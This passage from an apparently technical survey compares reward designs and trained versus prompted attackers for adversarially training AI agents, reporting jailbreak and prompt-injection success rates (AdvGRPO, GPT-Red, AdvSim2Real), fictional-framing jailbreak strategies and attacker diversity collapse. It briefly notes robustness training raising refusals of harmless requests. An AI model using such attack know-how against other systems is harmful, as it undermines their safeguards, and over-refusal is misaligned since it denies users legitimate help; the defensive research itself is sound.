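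| Reward | Formula | False record | Outdated record | Brief timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw failure | 1 − p | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Success flip | s | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| GenEnv's reward, with β = 10 | exp(−β(p − 0.5)²) | 0.08 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty | 1 − 2·abs(p − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Regret | p_h − p | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The success-flip row assumes that the agent's ordinary errors occur in the same runs with and without the fault. The regret row assumes that a hint raises the agent's success rate on the outdated record to 0.9 but doesn't help with the other two faults.

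#### Raw failure

A reward based on raw failure is highest for the false record, from which the agent can learn nothing. It also gives the emulator 0.1 for the brief timeout, although the agent would have made those errors anyway.

If the three faults form one GRPO group, their advantages are +1.27 for the false record, −0.09 for the outdated record and −1.18 for the timeout. The update makes the outdated record slightly less likely, even though it causes many failures, because the false record, which is an impossible fault, raises the group's average reward.

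A good validity check would solve most of this problem. If it excluded the false record, the outdated record would earn the highest raw-failure reward. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests agents with noisy instructions and tool responses, searches for the noise that lowers performance most while keeping the task solvable. It rewrites only the noise generator's system prompt, so the generator is a prompted emulator, but the same constraint would work in training. Deciding what is solvable is difficult because the false and outdated records can be identical apart from a date, and the check must detect that the date gives a careful agent a chance to succeed.

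#### The success flip

Hashmi and colleagues pay their adversary only when a run that succeeded without an injection fails with one. They first record several clean runs of each task. They then replay each run up to the chosen step, add the injection and let the agent continue. The reward is

R = Σ(cᵢ × bᵢ × vᵢ) / Σcᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if clean run i succeeded, bᵢ is 1 if the continuation with the injection failed, and vᵢ is 1 if the injection appeared on the page. They also subtract a penalty for proposals that resemble each other.

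In the refund example, nine of ten clean runs succeed. The reward counts only those nine, so the adversary no longer gets credit for the agent's own errors. The false record makes all nine fail and earns a reward of 9/9 = 1. With the outdated record, five of the ten runs succeed. If these are all among the original nine, four of the nine have flipped from success to failure, and the reward is 4/9 ≈ 0.44. The brief timeout flips none and earns 0.

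This works perfectly only if a replay reproduces the agent's luck as well as its actions. If the agent makes its ordinary errors after the lookup, at random and independently in each run, about one in ten of the clean successes would fail by chance after the brief timeout. The reward would be about 0.1, the same as with raw failure. The replay reliably excludes errors that the agent made before the fault, because such a run would already have failed when clean, but it only partly excludes later errors.

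Hashmi and colleagues compared clean and attacked runs with the same agent, task and seed, which gives a rough idea of how much noise remains. In 29.1% of pairs, the agent succeeded in the clean run but failed under attack. In 5.5%, the reverse happened, which they attribute to chance. If chance turns about as many successes into failures, it accounts for roughly a fifth of the 29.1%. These were separate evaluation runs with injections, so the share in training could differ.

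More continuations would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't help with the false record, which turns every clean success into a failure and earns the full reward. A clean success shows that the task was possible before the fault, but the fault may have made it impossible.

#### Success near one half

Guo and colleagues pay GenEnv's task generator according to how close the agent's success rate is to one half:

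R = exp(−β(p − 0.5)²)

A larger β makes the reward fall faster on either side of one half.

The p(1 − p) result behind this target comes from a short calculation. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the agent's update after a run is (r − p) times a term that makes the actions in that run more likely, where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A success occurs with probability p and has a squared factor of (1 − p)². A failure occurs with probability 1 − p and has a squared factor of p². The average is

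p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For the three faults, this gives 0, 0.25 and 0.09. The expression equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², which is why the reward depends on the squared distance from one half. The argument relies on the other term in the update having a similar size after successes and failures, and it covers a single decision, not a long series of tool calls.

Guo and colleagues estimate p from a limited number of runs, so the generator may sometimes get a higher reward for the worse task. They prove that the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of runs. By their formula, the chance for the outdated record and the brief timeout drops below 5% only after 124 runs of each. The formula greatly overestimates the chance of a mistake, but eight runs can still give the wrong order.

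GenEnv also updates its generator differently, by fine-tuning it on its own tasks with each task weighted in proportion to exp(R). Because R lies between 0 and 1, no task can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. A filter first removes every batch whose success rate is more than 0.1 away from one half. It would remove the false record and the brief timeout. With β = 10, the remaining batches have nearly equal weights, so selection depends mostly on the filter.

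The uncertainty reward, 1 − 2|p − ½|, has the same target. It comes from R-Zero, a system in which one model writes questions for another. In AdvSim2Real, Hashmi and colleagues use it for the model that writes tasks. The reward is 1 when p is ½ and falls linearly to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. One of their recorded training runs used six attempts per task, so the reward could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

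Both rewards discourage the false record without directly testing whether it is solvable, because an impossible fault has a success rate of 0. But they have two weaknesses when used to train an emulator rather than a task writer. First, neither formula accounts for what the agent would have done without the fault. If the agent normally succeeds on half of its refund tasks, an emulator that returns ordinary records earns the maximum reward.

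The other weakness is that a success rate of one half can be luck. Suppose the emulator returns two contradictory order records and the agent has no way to find out which is right. An agent that picks one at random succeeds half the time. The fault earns a reward of 1, and p(1 − p) is at its highest, but training would not improve the agent's guesses. The formula measures how strongly an update moves the agent's weights, and here the updates would move them in random directions.

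#### Regret

Regret is the difference between what an agent achieved and what it could have achieved in the same situation. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used it to train agents to find their way through mazes. They explain that an adversary with a raw-failure reward has an incentive to wall off the goal completely. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, and pays the adversary

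regret = (antagonist's score) − (first agent's score)

The adversary gets no reward if the goal is unreachable, because both agents score zero, or if both agents reach the goal equally well. It gets a reward only for a maze that the antagonist solves and the first agent doesn't. The antagonist shares the adversary's reward, so it trains to do well where the first agent does badly. As the first agent improves, simple mazes no longer earn the adversary a reward, so it has to build harder ones.

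Dennis and colleagues also prove that an agent that minimises its largest possible regret will succeed wherever success is possible. This holds if every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and if some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible. The max-min objective has no such guarantee. If even one environment is impossible, every agent has the same worst case, so the objective can't distinguish a careful agent from a careless one.

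To reduce noise, PAIRED takes the antagonist's best score over several runs and subtracts the first agent's average. If the refund agent filled both roles, the three faults would earn about 0, 0.5 and 0.1. These match the rewards for raw failure, except that the false record now earns nothing. A developer who can't run a second agent could therefore reward raw failure only when at least one continuation succeeds. Contradictory records would still pass this test, because a lucky guess counts as a success.

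*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the antagonist with a hint. A single model writes training environments as short programs and learns to solve them. It also writes a hint of a few sentences for each environment. The reward for writing an environment is the agent's average score over 16 runs with the hint minus its average score over 16 runs without it.

For the outdated record, the hint could be to compare the record's date with today's. In the example, this raises the agent's success rate from 0.5 to 0.9, so the regret is 0.4. The agent still fails 10% of the time because of its ordinary errors, which occur with and without the hint and so cancel out. Regret can therefore correct for both the agent's own errors and impossible faults. None of the other four rewards corrects for both.

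Liu and colleagues found that estimated regret fell below zero for long stretches with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. In theory, regret should never be negative, because extra information can't make an ideal agent worse. But hints can mislead a weak agent, and averages over 16 runs are noisy.

They therefore set negative values to zero and combine regret with a difficulty term. This term is highest when the agent succeeds in 40% to 60% of runs and lower outside that range. Its weight is 0.6 and that of regret is 0.4, so the reward they used depends more on a success rate near one half than on regret.

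They compared this combination with a reward based on how far the agent's score on an environment is from its recent average for that type of skill. Such a reward can be as high for an environment the agent always solves as for one it never solves. A 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning and programming tests rose from 50.2 to 58.3 with the combined reward and to 55.9 with the alternative. The environments were games rather than faulty tools, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of regret and the difficulty term.

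The hint could also cause a problem in an adversarial emulator, because whoever writes it probably knows the true order. If the hint discloses yesterday's refund, the agent can succeed even with the false record. The regret for the false record then rises from 0 to as much as 0.9, and the impossible fault becomes the most rewarding of the three for the emulator. Liu and colleagues instruct the model not to reveal the exact answer, but they describe one of their sample hints as giving the agent the key pattern almost outright. For the refund agent, it would be safer to write one fixed hint for each type of fault, such as a reminder to check the date, and to include only advice that the agent could follow using the responses it can see.

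## Do agents learn more from a trained adversary than from a prompted one?

Training usually makes an adversary better at causing failures. There is also some evidence that agents learn more from a trained adversary than from a prompted one, but this claim has much weaker support. The two claims need separate tests. Researchers can compare how many failures the adversaries cause by running both against the same fixed agent. To compare how much agents learn from them, researchers have to train two copies of an agent, one against each adversary, and then test both copies on problems neither has seen.

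The two tests can disagree, as with the false order record that defeats the refund agent every time but teaches it nothing.

A fair test also gives both adversaries the same base model, the same access to the agent and the same number of attempts. Otherwise a better starting model or a few extra tries could account for the whole difference. Compute is rarely equal, because training an adversary uses compute that prompting doesn't.

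### Causing failures

The cleanest comparison concerns jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a model the same attack instructions before and after training it with their method, AdvGRPO, and had both versions attack GPT-4.1. An attacker could send either a single message or up to five in a conversation. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack worked on two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Training used other AdvBench requests and none from HarmBench.

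| Attacker | AdvBench, prompted | AdvBench, trained | HarmBench, prompted | HarmBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one message | 15.8 | 72.5 | 29.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversation | 27.5 | 90.0 | 37.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one message | 23.3 | 79.1 | 33.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, conversation | 59.1 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, one message | 0.0 | 79.1 | 0.5 | 71.0 |

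Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on AdvBench by 56.7 percentage points when it could send only one message. The base model, instructions, target and message limit were the same for both versions. But the trained version had also spent 200 training steps attacking GPT-4.1, the target used in the test. Training probably taught more than how to exploit one target, since the trained 14B attacker succeeded 82% to 93% of the time in conversations with three models it had not trained against.

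Training adds less when the prompted attacker is already good. In conversations, the prompted 14B model succeeded on 59.1% of AdvBench requests, and training raised that by 30.9 points, about half the gain for the 7B model.

The 9B model has the largest gain, but much of it came from reducing self-censorship, since the model often censored output that it identified as an attack. Self-censorship matters less for tool emulators, because few models would refuse to write an outdated order record.

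A further test suggests that refusals did not hold back the other prompted attackers. If they had, we could learn little about emulators from the table. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a version of the 14B model with its refusals removed. On AdvBench, it succeeded 22.5% of the time with one message and 52.5% in conversations, slightly less than the unaltered model. Removing refusals alone did not make it a good attacker, so training must have taught the 14B model something about how to attack.

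A better plan can also help an attacker a great deal without adversarial training. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to stop refusing succeeded on 11.6% of AdvBench requests in ordinary multi-turn attacks, and on 45.8% when it followed Crescendo, a published procedure for multi-turn jailbreaks. A trained adversary may therefore have a large advantage only because the prompted one had poor instructions.

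#### GPT-Red and the model it started from

For injections, the best comparison is between GPT-Red, the attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained at OpenAI, and GPT-5.5, the model they started from. They built GPT-Red's training environments from tasks that OpenAI already used to train agents, such as browsing, reading email, calling functions and writing code. In each environment, GPT-Red has a goal, such as getting the agent to leak private data or delete a directory. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original tool response or file that it will edit.

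GPT-Red also has a terminal, where it drafts attacks and can write code to generate variations, and a query tool that runs the agent on its drafts. The query tool can return the agent's whole run, the probabilities of the agent's tokens and comments from judge models. Only the final draft counts towards the reward. Wallace and colleagues used about as much compute for this training as for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

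Prompted GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red were then tested against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people had planted injections for AI agents. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it had to submit an attack without trying it out, and significantly better when it could query the agent. GPT-Red did better still. It tended to make more queries than GPT-5.5, but it also succeeded more often at the same number of queries. In that comparison, the two had the same starting model, access and number of attempts, and differed only in training.

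In OpenAI's announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of these scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. That gap overstates the effect of training, because part of it comes from access to the agent. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans without querying the agent and improved when it was allowed to.

In a second test, the two models attacked a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker could attempt ten data-theft tasks in any order and use what it learned from one task on the next. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to succeed on harder ones. Prompting may likewise be enough for an emulator while the agent still has obvious weaknesses, and training may start to matter once the agent has overcome them.

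#### A large prompted model against small trained ones

An adversary's base model can matter more than its training. Hashmi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter adversary, Adv, to plant injections in simulated web pages and saved it after each of three rounds. They later gave the same job to Kimi-K3, a much more capable model that they only prompted, with the same instructions, view of the page and limit of one injection per run.

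The untrained agent, also a 4-billion-parameter model, completed 74.89% of its tasks without injections, 48.07% on average against the three trained adversaries, and 23.00% against the prompted Kimi-K3. A strong prompted model can therefore lower task completion far more than a weak trained one, but the comparison doesn't show that prompting beats training, because the adversaries' base models were not equally strong.

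Part of the difference comes from how often each adversary acted. Kimi-K3 requested an injection in 95% to 98% of runs, while the trained adversaries requested one in 66.5% to 81%, depending on the version. In the runs where a trained adversary requested an injection, the untrained agent completed 41.75% of its tasks. By this rough estimate, frequency explains about 6 points of the 25-point gap between 48.07% and 23.00%.

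Kimi-K3 was also clearly better at writing requests that the page simulator would carry out, which is a different skill from misleading an agent. Each request names text that should appear on the page. The simulator displayed Kimi-K3's text in 72% to 81% of runs, but it displayed the trained adversaries' exact text in fewer than 1 in 200. Some of the trained adversaries' pages may have carried the injection in other words, since completion still fell.

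The test may also have put the trained adversaries at a disadvantage. During training, they planned their injection from the first page alone, but in the test they watched the run and had to decide at each step whether to act.

Hashmi and colleagues did not test the 4B adversary before its training, so the total effect of that training is unknown. Later saved versions were harder for the untrained agent, which completed 51.11% of tasks against the first, 48.00% against the second and 45.11% against the third. Even if the adversary had kept lowering the agent's score by about 3 points per round, it would have needed many more rounds to match Kimi-K3.

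### Making a sturdier agent

Wallace and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what agents learn. They trained agents against three kinds of attacker:

- a fixed, prompted model
- a fixed, prompted model that could query the agent and revise its attack
- a model that they trained at the same time as the agent, an arrangement called self-play

Wallace and colleagues then used held-out tests to measure how well the agents resisted attacks. Agents trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. They report the result in a graph but don't state the size of the difference in the text.

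The setting was direct injection, which is quite different from a faulty tool. The attacker writes a chat message that tries to make the agent break a higher-priority instruction, for example by revealing a secret PIN, and a program checks whether the agent did. The agent doesn't call any tools.

The second attacker in the list is the most useful comparison for tool emulators. It is a prompted adversary with feedback, so it can adapt to whatever the agent has just learned, but it still produced a less robust agent than the self-play attacker did. Access to the current agent therefore can't explain all of self-play's advantage. However, a self-play attacker both grows stronger and keeps changing, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Updating the attacker also takes extra compute, which might have benefited the other agents if the researchers had used it to train them more.

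One way to separate the effects would be to finish training an attacker, freeze it and use it to train a new agent. OpenAI did something similar when it used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. In a repeat of the competition exercise, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written injections from the competition, apart from one that the grader had scored wrongly.

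In some stricter tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets, and all tool-using programming tasks, out of this training. By the end of training, resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. A trained adversary can therefore teach an agent resistance that carries over to new attacks, even after the adversary's own weights stop changing. But OpenAI didn't train another GPT-5.6 on injections from a prompted model, so we can't tell how much a prompted adversary would have achieved.

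#### Does a stronger adversary teach more?

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained two copies of a 7B chat model to resist jailbreaks, one against a 7B attacker and one against a 14B attacker. Jailbreaks from the standard WildJailbreak test worked 85.9% of the time on the original model, 31.7% on the copy trained against the 7B attacker, and 21.2% on the copy trained against the 14B attacker. The copy trained against the 14B attacker also did better on the three other safety tests, though by less than 2 points on two of them.

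A repeat with the 14B attacker suggests the same. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the finished chat model 32.1% of the time when the attacker it trained against had no earlier practice, compared with 21.8% when that attacker had practised first. These are averages over three training runs, and the results without practice varied so widely (a standard deviation of 16.9 points) that the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that an unpractised attacker almost always fails, so the chat model's rewards barely vary and it has little to learn from.

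This would also apply to a weak prompted adversary. But all of these attackers were learning during the experiment, so the results concern the adversary's strength, not whether it was prompted or trained. If strength is what matters, agents might also learn well from a capable prompted model such as Kimi-K3, which Hashmi and colleagues used only for testing.

The more robust chat model also refused more harmless requests. It answered 88.8% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 95.6% for the copy trained against the 7B attacker and 99.2% for the original. Agents that use tools could also learn to refuse too much. The refund agent could avoid every double refund by refusing all refunds, so testing what it has learned requires ordinary orders as well as faulty ones.

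#### Training the simulator in GenEnv

Guo and colleagues compared two versions of GenEnv's simulator, one trained alongside the agent to write tasks of medium difficulty and one with fixed weights. The agent and both simulators started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Throughout ten rounds of agent training, both simulators wrote new tasks based on the same 544 original tasks.

The agent that trained with the updated simulator reached a validation score of 0.458 on BFCL, the test of tool calling. Guo and colleagues put its advantage over the agent with the fixed simulator at 12.3%, and their wording leaves open whether that is a relative gain or a difference in points:

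- If it is relative, the agent with the fixed simulator scored about 0.458/1.123 = 0.408.
- If it is absolute, that agent scored 0.458 − 0.123 = 0.335.

The paper elsewhere uses a percent sign for a difference in points. Its 40.3% gain on ALFWorld, a test of household tasks described in text, is 54.5 minus 14.2. This makes the absolute reading somewhat more likely, though not certain. On either reading, training the simulator added at least 5 points.

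A third agent scored 0.438 after training on extra tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, had written in advance. Guo and colleagues say this is 3.3 times more synthetic data than GenEnv used, but they compare the 1,777 Gemini tasks with the 544 original tasks and leave out the tasks that GenEnv's simulator wrote during training. The fixed simulator wrote four variations of each original task per round, or 21,760 over ten rounds. If the trained simulator wrote as many, its agent had about twelve times as many generated tasks as the Gemini agent.

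The result suggests that a large supply of new tasks from a small model, matched to the agent's ability, can train the agent slightly better than a small fixed set from a strong model, though the margin is only 2 points. It therefore doesn't show that a trained simulator needs less data.

The advantage over the fixed simulator is more convincing, because both simulators wrote new tasks as the agent learned. The agent initially succeeded on 13.8% of the generated tasks, and this share later settled between 40% and 60%. The learning signal at 13.8% is 0.119 by the p(1 − p) formula, less than half its maximum of 0.25. The rise in the success rate must partly reflect the agent's improvement. But the tasks didn't simply become easier, since the average length of the agent's required responses grew from 137 to 204 tokens in the first six rounds.

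A prompted simulator might achieve the same balance if a program adjusted its instructions, as in TRUSTEE. Guo and colleagues did not test such a version, so their result shows that difficulty should adjust to the agent's ability, but not that this requires reinforcement learning.

### What the agent learned in AdvSim2Real

Hashmi and colleagues trained their web agent in two stages, which lets us compare ordinary and adversarial practice. In the first stage, a task writer produced injection-free tasks that the agent solved about half the time. In the second, the adversary and the agent took turns training for three rounds. The agent's practice in this stage was meant to be half new attacks, a quarter attacks from earlier rounds and a quarter clean tasks.

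The test had 150 form-filling tasks, such as choosing the cheapest product that meets a list of conditions. A fixed page simulator produced the web pages, and a fixed language model judged whether the agent had completed each task. In a separate experiment, Hashmi and colleagues skipped the first stage and began the adversarial rounds with an untrained agent and task writer. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with the middle column of results averaged over the three trained adversaries.

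| Agent's training | No injections | Trained adversaries | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.89 | 48.07 | 23.00 |
| Ordinary stage only | 79.33 | 54.34 | no test |
| Adversarial stage only | 76.67 | 57.04 | no test |
| Both stages | 81.33 | 57.48 | 30.72 |

Completion against the trained adversaries rose by 9.41 points over both stages. Ordinary practice, before the agent had seen any injections, accounted for 6.27 of those points. The first round of practice raised completion under attack to 54.74%, and the next two rounds produced no lasting gain. The adversarial stage then added the remaining 3.14 points.

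Adversarial practice can contribute more than a third of the gain. An agent that skipped the ordinary stage still gained 8.97 points from the adversarial one. Either stage alone provides most of the improvement, and doing both adds little more. This is probably because both stages teach the agent to fill in forms, since an attacked task is still a form-filling task and a quarter of the adversarial stage was clean practice.

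Skipping the ordinary training stage lowered the final agent's score by 4.67 points on tasks without injections, but by only 0.44 points under attack. However, the agent that skipped it also had less training overall, which may partly explain the 4.67-point drop.

Training also made the agent harder to divert, so better form-filling does not explain the whole gain under attack. Hashmi and colleagues took the tasks each agent had completed without an injection and counted how often it failed them with one. Averaged over the three adversaries, the untrained agent failed 42.7% of these tasks and the fully trained agent failed 35.6%.

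The agent also improved unevenly during the adversarial stage. Completion fell slightly in the first round, both with and without injections, but later rounds more than made up for it. By the end of the stage, the agent had gained 5.78 points against the first version of the adversary but only 1.11 against the third. Hashmi and colleagues trained one agent and tested its final version three times, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Before this stage, the score against the trained adversaries had a standard deviation of 2.93 points between test runs, almost as large as the 3.14-point gain.

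Qwen3.5-9B, an untrained model about twice the size of the fully trained 4B agent, was roughly as robust. It completed 56.96% of tasks against the trained adversaries, compared with 57.48% for the 4B agent. On clean tasks, the 4B agent was about 3 points ahead.

#### Against an adversary it had not met

The fully trained agent completed 30.72% of tasks against Kimi-K3, up from 23.00% for the untrained agent, a gain of 7.72 points (33.6% relative). This is the best sign that the agent learned something general, because Kimi-K3 was not used in training.

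Most of the agent's gain against Kimi-K3 was already present after the first adversarial round, when it completed 29.67% of tasks. But Hashmi and colleagues did not test the agent against Kimi-K3 at the end of the ordinary stage, so this gain could have come from ordinary training. When the agent went through both stages, most of its gain against the trained adversaries came from the ordinary stage, and the same may be true of its gain against Kimi-K3.

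Part of the improvement came from the agent finishing more often. Against Kimi-K3, the untrained agent used up its 12 actions without sending a final message in 28.3% of runs, compared with 15.4% for the fully trained agent. An agent that works through a form efficiently leaves less opportunity for an injection to use up its actions.

A single injection per run from Kimi-K3 still lowered the fully trained agent's completion rate by about 50 points, a drop much larger than the gain.

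#### In a real browser

All the figures so far depend on a simulated web page and a language model's judgement. To check them, Hashmi and colleagues ran the untrained agent and the three agents from the ordinary stage in a real Chromium browser, without injections. A program compared each submitted form with the correct answers and checked that the agent hadn't touched protected fields or pressed forbidden buttons.

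The success rate rose from 25.56% for the untrained agent to 31.78%, 43.56% and 44.44% after the first, second and third rounds. So ordinary practice did help, and by much more than the 4.44 points measured in the simulator. The agents mainly became better at finishing. The share of runs in which they never submitted the form fell from 16.2% to 2.0%, but after training about half of all runs still ended with at least one wrong value in the submitted form.

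The browser tests also showed how lenient the simulator and the judge were. They had passed the untrained agent on 74.89% of tasks, almost three times its success rate in the browser. Some of the difference comes from badly formatted actions, which the simulator accepted and the browser rejected. But the judge also accepted wrong answers. On tasks that required choosing an item that met several conditions, the judge passed 40% to 58% of the simulated runs, though none of the agents submitted a fully correct form in the browser.

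No agent from the adversarial stage ran in the browser, and no browser test included injections, so all the evidence for the gains in robustness comes from the simulator and the judge. The judge sometimes counted a change in the agent's report as a failure. In 13.4% of the cases where an injection turned a success into a failure, the agent took exactly the same actions and only its final message differed. In one type of case, the simulator showed a false notice that the form had not gone through, and the agent passed this on to the user, though an honest agent could hardly have done anything else. The equivalent for an adversarial tool emulator would be a false response to a correct call.

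### Ordinary tool faults

These comparisons covered jailbreaks, injections and generated tasks, but not ordinary faults such as timeouts or outdated records, where training may have a smaller advantage. A jailbreak attacker can write almost anything, so training can find many kinds of persuasion, whereas an emulator of faults can return only what the real tool could have returned. If a developer already has a good list of faults, a prompted emulator may cover most of what a trained one would find. Training would then help mainly with choosing when to introduce a fault and which field to change, such as omitting yesterday's refund from the record just before the agent decides whether to pay.

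Learning to resist injections may not help an agent deal with faults either, since the agents Mazumder and Lia tested did far better with injections than with stale data.

To test this directly with the refund agent, developers would start two emulators from the same model and give both the same list of faults, validity check and record of the agent's past failures. They would update the weights of only one. They would then train one copy of the agent with each emulator, using the same number of agent runs, and a third copy with tools that always work. The third copy would show how much of the gain came from ordinary practice, which accounted for much of the gain in AdvSim2Real. A fourth copy could train with a larger prompted emulator to test whether a better model would be a simpler solution than reinforcement learning. The developers would then test all four copies on faults recorded from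 real tools, mixed with ordinary orders to catch an agent that had merely learned to refuse refunds.

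## Why does a trained adversary settle on a few kinds of failure?

An adversary's reward usually depends on how often the agent fails, not on how many different ways it fails. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the adversary repeat whatever has worked best so far, and its outputs can narrow to a few similar strategies. Researchers call this diversity collapse or mode collapse.

A KL penalty slows the narrowing by keeping the adversary close to its starting model, and its weight determines how much variety remains.

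### The penalty against the reward

Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model produces output y, π(y) for the trained adversary's probability, R(y) for the average reward of that output, and b for the weight of the penalty. Training maximises

Σ π(y)R(y) − b Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of what the best policy looks like. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total. This means that

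R(y) − b log(π(y)/π₀(y))

has the same value for every output. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/b)

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies this as the Boltzmann distribution from physics, with temperature in place of b.

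Suppose the refund emulator can produce four types of fault, all of which pass the validity check, and starts out producing them equally often. The table shows how often each type makes the agent fail and what share of outputs it would make up under the best policy.

| Fault | Agent's failure rate | Share before training | Share at b = 0.1 | Share at b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | 0.6 | 25% | 66.2% | 99.3% |
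| Record of another order | 0.5 | 25% | 24.4% | 0.7% |
| Record cut off before the refund field | 0.4 | 25% | 9.0% | 0.005% |
| Timeout | 0.1 | 25% | 0.4% | almost 0 |

Returning the record of another order is nearly as damaging as returning an outdated record, but the adversary almost never does it at b = 0.02. The outdated record's share is exp(0.1/b) times as large, which is 2.7 times at b = 0.1 and 148 times at b = 0.02. Training raises the adversary's average success rate from 0.40 to 0.56 at b = 0.1 and to 0.60 at b = 0.02, so the lower b adds only four percentage points while removing nearly all the remaining variety.

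GRPO narrows the outputs more than you would expect from the coefficient, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. With failure rates like these, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so dividing by it has the same effect as halving b. At a coefficient of 0.1, the outdated record's share would be about 87% rather than 66%.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. Without any penalty, the best policy in the example returns only outdated records, however small their advantage in reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes instead that the penalty prevents collapse, based on a proof that every output the reference model could produce keeps some probability under the penalty. The proof is correct,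 but these probabilities can be too small to matter. At b = 0.02, the record of another order appears about once in 150 outputs and the cut-off record about once in 22,000.

Under the formula, equally damaging faults keep their original proportions, but real training may not preserve them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a network usually can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. When b is small, even a slight gain in success outweighs closeness to the reference model, so a policy that repeats one reliable output scores higher than a varied one that sometimes makes mistakes. For example, an emulator that always returns the same kind of outdated record would break the validity check's rules less often than one that attempts many kinds of fault.

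In 1,000 faulty lookups, the b = 0.02 emulator returns about 993 outdated records and about 7 records of another order. An agent that practises with it can do well just by learning to compare the record's date with today's. That check doesn't catch a record of the wrong order that carries today's date. Once the agent has learned the check, nearly all its rollouts succeed, so it has little left to learn from.

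### Repeated prompts and repeated framings

Collapse appeared in some of the earliest work on trained adversaries, including that of Perez and colleagues. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-large, a small early language model, to write prompts that drew toxic text from a larger version of GPT-2. They rewarded the adversary partly for how much the prompts in a batch differed from each other. With this reward for variety, 31% of the target's completions were toxic, compared with under 1% of the text it wrote unprompted. Without it, the adversary's prompts consisted almost entirely of two common words, and none of the completions were toxic.

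The formula doesn't predict this result, since the best policy would at least repeat something that works. The adversary probably got stuck early. In a second experiment, which tried to elicit false statements from a version of GPT-3, the adversary without the variety term wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. Casper and colleagues still saw some collapse when they included the term.

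More recent adversaries write fluent and varied sentences, but their strategies can still converge. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their jailbreak attackers settled on a narrow set of framings, even with a KL coefficient of 0.1. They tried two remedies that act on token entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each next token is:

- An entropy bonus rewards unpredictability in the first five tokens, where the attacker commits to a strategy. It applies only when entropy falls below a set level.
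- On-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO) rescales the updates to individual tokens so that, on balance, entropy neither rises nor falls.

They trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers for 200 steps each against GPT-4.1 and sampled eight attacks per harmful request. In the table, lower word overlap and higher embedding distance mean more variety. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together.

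| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 83.9 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Word overlap (Self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO changed very little. The entropy bonus increased variety somewhat but lowered attack success by about ten points, and a slightly larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. The researchers read the attacks and found that the attackers with no remedy or with OPEFO almost always used a fictional framing. The attacker with the entropy bonus used a wider range of pretexts, but all of them placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

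Token entropy can also miss this kind of narrowing in a tool emulator. An emulator could have high token entropy because it generates a new customer, price and delivery note every time, even though every record it returns has the same fault.

### Tava's three training runs

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared trained attackers with each other, so their table doesn't show how much variety training removed. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this loss of variety in three runs of a similar jailbreak experiment. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small chat model. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker got two GRPO updates, and then the target got one update that taught it to refuse attacks that had worked. The attacker's reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, and the KL coefficient was only 0.005.

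After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that Tava had kept out of training. The diversity measure, attack diversity retention (ADR), compares the spread of these attacks with the spread before training:

ADR = Σ d(after training) / Σ d(before training)

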